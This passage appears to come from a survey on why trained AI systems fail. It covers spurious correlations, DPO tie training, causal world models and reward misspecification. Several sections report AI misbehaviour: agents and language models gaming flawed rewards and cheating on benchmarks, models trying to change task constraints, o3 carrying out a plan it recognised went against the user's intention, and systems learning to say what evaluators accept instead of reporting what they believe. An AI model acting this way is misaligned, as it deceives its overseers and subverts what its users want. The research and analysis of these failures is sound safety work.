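Developers of language models can also switch training methods, but this is not a dependable remedy for failures from confounded data. Supervised fine-tuning imitates example answers, DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single answers marked good or bad. In 2025, researchers compared the three on data with 10% or 90% spurious correlation. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90%. DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning,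 while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks that relied heavily on context.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why DPO can learn a shortcut from correct preferences. Let μ be the average difference in features between preferred and rejected answers, and let Σ contain the average products of these differences. When the model's rewards for the two answers are close, training settles at

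θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹ μ,

where θ is the change in the model's weights from the base policy, and β sets how strongly training discourages such changes.

Suppose there are two features, quality and a flattering tone. Preferred answers score 0.5 higher on both, on average. Each feature has a mean squared difference of 1, and the average product of the two differences is 0.6. Leaving out the factor 2/β, the weight on tone is

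(0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.31,

and the weight on quality is the same. More comparisons from the same source only estimate μ and Σ more precisely, so the weight on tone remains. There is an exception: if preferred answers scored only 0.3 higher on tone, its weight would be zero, because tone would then add nothing to what quality already predicted.

The proposed remedy, *tie training*, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant features, and labels one answer in each pair the winner at random. If the model gives one answer a reward 2 higher than the other, its average loss on the pair is 1.13, compared with 0.69 if it gives both the same reward. Training therefore pushes the model towards rewarding both answers equally.

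| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on tone | Better answer's average lead | Lead if tone reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Half ties | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Moya and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to choose between hotels, on data in which irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated with hotel quality. When they reversed this correlation, accuracy was 64% after ordinary training and 87% after training with ties. Accuracy on familiar data stayed at 92%. In a smaller network, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed near 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

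Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) found in *Selective Tie Learning* that the most useful ties are usually those on which the trained model has the strongest preference, since the model learns nothing from a tie on which it is already indifferent. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed correlation, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. Both papers used artificial correlations, and finding reliable ties in ordinary preference data remains an open problem.

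Tie training also depends on someone correctly judging that two answers are equally good. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, describes the method as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, not for a misspecified reward. If a careful judge picks the ties, training can reduce the model's reliance on features that would fool a hasty judge, but not on those that fool the careful judge too.

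### Mismatched remedies

If a system is trained to predict the wrong target, more data makes it predict that target more precisely. With a hundred times as many patients, the care-management algorithm would estimate average costs about ten times as precisely, but the gap between cost and need would stay the same.

The reverse mistake is to correct the score but keep the confounded data. Suppose raters favoured long answers, so the longer answer won 90 of 100 comparisons. The developers switch to raters who judge only content, and the longer answer still wins 80 because it was better in those pairs. A reward model based only on length is now 80% accurate, down from 90%. The new judgements are all correct, but the developers still need more pairs in which the shorter answer is better or the two are equally good.

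A penalty for leaving the base policy can also preserve a shortcut, if the base policy already uses it. With the usual KL penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) × e^(S/β),

where π₀ is its probability under the base policy. Suppose the base model flatters 90% of the time and answers honestly 10% of the time, and a corrected score gives 1 for honesty and 0 for flattery. With β = 1, the trained model is honest only 23% of the time. With β = 0.2 it is honest 94% of the time, but it is also freer to exploit any errors that remain in the score.

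Tie training with DPO has the same limitation, because θ measures change from the base policy. If the base model picks the more flattering of two equally good answers nine times out of ten, the trained model will keep that habit even with perfect indifference in θ. Training on pairs in which the less flattering answer is better could remove the habit. However, the post on tie training warns that developers can build such pairs only for cues they can name, and that too many of these pairs would teach the model to avoid the cue.

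### Whether testing makes diagnosis unnecessary

Arguably, developers don't need any of these distinctions, because the same remedy can repair both faults. They could look for cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree, test the system on them, and add the failures to the training data with correct scores. These tests would have exposed the coin-running agent, the cost algorithm and the padded answers. The added cases break misleading correlations and provide correct scores where they were missing or wrong.

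This is good advice for finding failures, but it requires a source for the new scores. For the cost algorithm, the developers would have needed a separate measure of health. Once they had one, comparing it with the cost label on the existing data would have revealed the specification fault with almost no extra work. If they had added a few new cases without changing the old labels, the model would still have been trained mostly on the wrong target.

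Suitable test cases can also be scarce. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) notes that validation data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, with very few exceptions. If a classifier is right on 80% of only ten such exceptions, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, too large to choose between most remedies. The method that worked most consistently in the paper's comparison generates altered images as extra training data and does not need group labels.

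Finally, a fixed set of tests cannot keep up with a system that searches for high scores, such as the language model that learned to write high-scoring nonsense.

### An order of checks

For an unexplained failure, it makes sense to start with the checks that need no retraining:

1. **Reproduce the failure and check for lost skill.** An agent that gets stuck may simply be unable to handle the new setting, so neither fault need be involved.
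2. **Score the bad behaviour with the training score.** A high score points to a specification fault. A low score points towards the data, but does not clear the score on other cases.
3. **Compare the score with an independent judgement of the intended goal.** The sample should include ordinary training cases and the highest-scoring cases the system has found, because a score can be right on the first and wrong on the second.
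4. **Change the suspected cue and nothing else.** Moving the coin or padding an answer shows whether the system relies on the cue. Asking raters about the same altered cases shows whether they do too.
5. **Run the same checks on earlier stages.** The base policy may already have the habit, or the reward model may have learned it from its own data.
6. **Correct the score first, then the data.** New cases are of little use until there is a reliable way to score them. Retraining should start from before the system learned the shortcut, and the repair test can help if the cause is still unclear.
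7. **Search for failures again.** The repaired system may have found another shortcut or another error in the score, and the old test cases will not reveal it.

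## What each kind of failure predicts about more capable systems

As systems become more capable, they seem likely to make fewer errors from confounded data but to game flawed objectives more. A classifier with more data and a better model of cause and effect should rely less on photographers' tags, while an agent that searches better should find more tricks like nudging the Pinball table. Some evidence supports both predictions, but each holds only under certain conditions.

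### Whether more data removes confounding

More data can remove a shortcut if it fails on some of the new cases. But if the records omit the confounder, even unlimited and varied data may not be enough. This problem affects any system that learns by minimizing its average error on a fixed collection of records, as language models do in the first stage of training.

In the ice cream example, suppose the records show what people wore and bought but not the weather or the town. People bought ice cream on 74% of shorts days in the sunnier town and 50% in the cloudier one. A thousand days from each town include 680 shorts days in total, and people bought ice cream on 460 of them, or 68%. A system trained on these records will predict 68% for shorts days in both towns, which is too low for the sunnier town and too high for the cloudier one. More days from the same towns would make the 68% more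 precise but would not correct either error.

Labelling each day with its town would correct both predictions, but the labels still wouldn't show what happens if somebody hides the trousers (the correct figures are 50% and 26%). This matters when developers use a system trained on prediction to make decisions, because its actions are interventions.

The argument fails if other clues reveal the hidden cause. If the records also included sunscreen and umbrellas, a large network could infer the weather, and shorts would add nothing to its predictions. But the same records may fit several guesses about hidden causes, and it may take an experiment to tell which is right.

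Language models also learn from reports of other people's experiments, which is how most people learn that smoking causes cancer. But a model may not use what it has learned about a causal problem, like the models that described the effect of past treatment decisions but then wrote code that ignored it. Developers can also supply the missing interventions by continuing to train a model on the results of its own actions, but this comes too late if an early action does lasting damage.

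Current systems perform poorly in unfamiliar conditions. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) found that plans made with most learned world models failed much more often after even mild changes to the scene. The tests don't show whether confounding was the cause. Larger models aren't reliably better, as Tien and colleagues found with their robots' reward models.

### Why robust agents need causal knowledge

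A very robust system must have learned a good deal about causes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent that knows how its environment has changed and must make a good decision without retraining. They proved that, for almost all tasks, if the agent makes the best decision under every mixture of a large class of interventions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its reward.

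The proof looks for the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether a resident of the cloudier town will buy ice cream. With probability q, someone has hidden the resident's trousers; otherwise, someone has made sure the resident buys ice cream. The chance of a purchase is

0.26q + (1 − q).

The best policy is to bet on a purchase when q is below 0.68 and against one otherwise. An agent that used the observed figure of 0.50 instead of 0.26 would bet on a purchase for every q below 1. The value of q at which an agent switches its bet therefore shows whether it has learned the effect of an intervention or only a correlation.

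If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best, the reconstructed model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the reward is known and that the agent's decisions don't change the environment in ways that affect the reward. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions do change their environment, such as factory robots.

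Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that can achieve many goals in one environment. Suppose an agent can handle any goal with up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the agent's behaviour reveals P with an error of at most

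√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and n = 101, the error is at most 7 percentage points when P is 50%. When P is 1%, the limit is 1.4 points, which is more than P itself. The theorem therefore allows a very capable agent to know almost nothing about rare events, which may include the cases where a shortcut fails.

These theorems are consistent with the argument about hidden causes. They prove what a capable agent must have learned, but they don't show that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If hidden causes leave several models equally plausible, a larger network trained on the same data may still learn the wrong one.

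*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical system that knows exactly how two treatments, here called a tablet and an injection, affect its patients. The system must then treat patients whose blood pressure another drug holds constant. The table shows the success rates under two causal models that match on everything seen in training.

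| Patients | Tablet | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, other model | 80% | 40% |

The system's choices in training don't reveal which model it uses, so an observer cannot predict which treatment it will choose for the new patients. More records of the same kind would not show which treatment is better for them.

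### Better planning towards the wrong goal

An agent with a correct causal model could still have the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt show that an agent can use the same causal model to make good decisions for any reward defined on its environment, including one that nobody intended.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and another that estimates their reward. Improving the predictions should make the agent less clumsy, but if the reward estimates are wrong, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. The feeding robot's learned reward was higher when the spoon was behind the person's head. If the robot planned this way with a poor model of its own arm, it might often miss that spot and leave the spoon near the mouth. An accurate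 model could let it reach the spot reliably.

Ngo and colleagues argue that a very capable system that understood what its designers wanted would not necessarily adopt that goal, because the system doesn't choose its own goals. Training selects them for low error and for other properties, such as simplicity, that need not make them desirable. OpenAI's o3 has already recognized that a plan went against the user's intention and still carried it out.

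Ngo and colleagues expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many accidental correlations between rewards and other features. Others may survive because they hold in almost every task. For example, many real tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce a goal of acquiring them. This is a conjecture about future systems, but adding more ordinary tasks would not remove this kind of confounding.

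### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

The best-known early evidence that gaming grows with capability comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They tested nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments: traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They increased the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In other experiments they varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

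With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine flawed rewards, and four of those drops were sudden. The table shows one reward from each environment.

| Environment | Score | True reward | What larger networks did | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed | Short commutes | Stopped a car from joining the motorway | Sudden fall |
| Pandemic | Health and the economy | Also political cost | Imposed restrictions earlier | Sudden fall |
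| Insulin | Low health risk | Low cost | Gave more insulin | Fall |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting | Game points | Flew better and survived longer | Rise |

The insulin result depends on a debatable choice of goal. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, and priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. But the larger networks reduced the health risk, so many patients and doctors would prefer their treatment.

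The other ways of increasing capability gave similar but weaker results. With a Riverraid reward that barely penalized jerky movement, longer training raised the true reward at first, then lowered it. More precise control of the cars left the score roughly constant but reduced the true reward. More testing for infections in the pandemic slightly reduced the true reward.

A gradual gain in skill can cause a sudden fall in performance on the intended task. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for joining the motorway, while blocking the ramp earns 12 if it works and nothing if it fails. Blocking earns more on average only if it works more than 83% of the time. An agent whose success rate at blocking rises from 80% to 85% would switch from joining to blocking, with no warning in its earlier results. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes by comparing agents with a smaller, trusted one,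 but every method they tried had an AUC below 0.60 on at least one task.

### Cheating across model generations

Pan and colleagues kept each flawed reward fixed while they made the agents stronger. Developers of commercial models also change their rewards and training methods between generations, and recent measurements do not show cheating rising steadily.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a test of cheating on programming problems, found that Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at higher rates on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of those, against 145 unambiguous ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated in 0.6% of cases and completed 82.0% of tasks, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated and completed 88.5%. The drop in cheating is small, but the more capable model at least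 did not cheat more.

The highest rate in that test was 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares this with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and treats the gap as suggestive evidence about the effects of that training. It draws no general conclusion about scale, because cheating rates also depend on the model's design, the prompts and the mix of tasks. Late-2026 models still range from under 1% to over 60% on Gray Swan's tests.

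A model can cheat less often without having become worse at finding exploits. Suppose one model finds an exploit in half of its tasks and uses 10% of those it finds, so it cheats in 5% of tasks. A stronger model that finds an exploit in 90% of tasks but uses only 1% of them would cheat in 0.9% of tasks. Better search predicts that models will find more exploits, but not that they will cheat more, because better training can make them less inclined to use the exploits they find.

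The cheating may also have moved to tasks that the tests leave out, and *EvilGenie* could not rule out that it had shifted to harder problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions of the task. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found lower rates of cheating on a harder set of programming problems, probably because cheating was also harder to carry out there. Harder tasks can therefore give models more reason to cheat while making the cheating less likely to succeed.

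Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears in longer runs. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models often played several games before discovering an exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. If a model had a 10% chance of discovering an exploit in each game and used it in every game from then on, its chance of cheating would rise from 10% in the first game to 88% in the twentieth. Agents that work for longer could therefore cheat more often even if they were no more inclined to cheat at the start.

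### When nobody can check the answer

A stronger system may also know things that its evaluators cannot check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train such a system to report what it believes. In one of the paper's examples, a model labels code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer judges its labels.

An answer counts as *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer that the evaluator believes. Suppose a perfectly capable system labels 1,000 pieces of code in training.

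| Engineer's errors in training | Answers accepted under the honest rule | Answers accepted under the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 predictable errors | 980 | 1,000 |
| 20 random errors | 980 | 980 |

If the evaluator makes errors that the system can learn to predict, an evaluation simulator earns a higher score. Friedl and colleagues prove that in this case every *robustly capable* agent, one that earns the highest possible score under every change to its environment, is an evaluation simulator. A weaker system might not be able to predict the errors, so greater capability makes this failure more likely.

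Their impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code with very subtle bugs. "Be honest" and "say what the evaluator accepts" then fit the training data equally well. If the training procedure does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce one that says what the evaluator accepts. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

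It rests on several assumptions. The developers and the system must describe the world with the same variables, and every question must be about the value of one of them. The result about predictable errors is also subject to some of Richens and Everitt's restrictions. The most important assumption is that training doesn't favour any agent over another that is equally successful. Real training has inductive biases, which could favour either rule. Honesty may be simpler because it doesn't require a model of the engineer, but a language model may already have one from training on a great deal of human opinion. Developers could also try to distinguish the two rules by examining the system's internal workings, since the theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour.

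### Whether the distinction survives

Suppose the code-checking model gets perfect marks throughout training and becomes an evaluation simulator. If the score is defined as the engineer's approval, the score departs from the intended goal once the model meets a bug the engineer would miss, so the fault is in the specification. If the score is defined as whether the label is correct, it matches the intended goal everywhere, and the fault is that the training data contained no bugs the engineer would miss. Every mark given in training fits both definitions.

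The repair test doesn't show which kind of failure this is. The existing marks are all correct, so there is nothing in them to fix. Adding code with subtle bugs would make things worse if the same engineer marked it, because the engineer's errors would reward the simulator. The only repair that works is to add new cases with more reliable marks, which changes both the data and the score. So the distinction no longer helps developers choose a remedy for questions that nobody can check.

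It still helps when someone can check a sample of the answers later, perhaps by running the code for a year. If the engineer made predictable errors during training, the specification was faulty from the start, and more marks from the same engineer will reinforce the fault. If the engineer made none, the existing marks are sound, and developers can keep them while they look for cases where the two rules give different answers.

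### Evidence that would count against each view

The claim that capability cures confounding, for example, is easier to judge once it is clear what result would refute it.

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability cures confounding | Larger models trained on the same data rely less on a misleading cue | Larger models rely on the cue just as much when researchers change it |
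| Fixed data leave some confounding | Failures persist when the records contain no trace of a hidden cause | Models trained only on such records reliably predict the effects of new interventions |
| Better search increases gaming | If a flawed score stays the same, stronger agents eventually get worse true results | True results keep improving although agents could exploit the flaw |
| Training determines how much models game | Cheating falls when developers improve rewards and training | Cheating rises with capability despite those improvements |
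| Systems learn what evaluators accept | Answers match the evaluator's mistakes on questions too hard for the evaluator | Answers are correct on those questions |

The evidence on confounding is mixed. In the option-A experiment, the larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, but a Llama model of similar size did not. On gaming, Pan and colleagues' results support the search view when the flaw stays fixed, though for four of their nine rewards, true reward did not fall as the networks grew. The recent comparisons between generations fit the training view better, but they don't separate a model's ability to cheat from its inclination to do so. Researchers could also tell each model to look for exploits, which would measure its ability, and compare the result with its behaviour under ordinary instructions.

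Researchers can test the last view by giving the evaluator less information than they have. They could plant bugs that the engineer is known to miss, train a model only on code that the engineer judges correctly, and then ask it about the code with the planted bugs. If it reports the bugs, it has not learned to simulate the engineer. If it approves the code, the researchers would need to check whether it can find the bugs, since a model that cannot find them would also approve the code.
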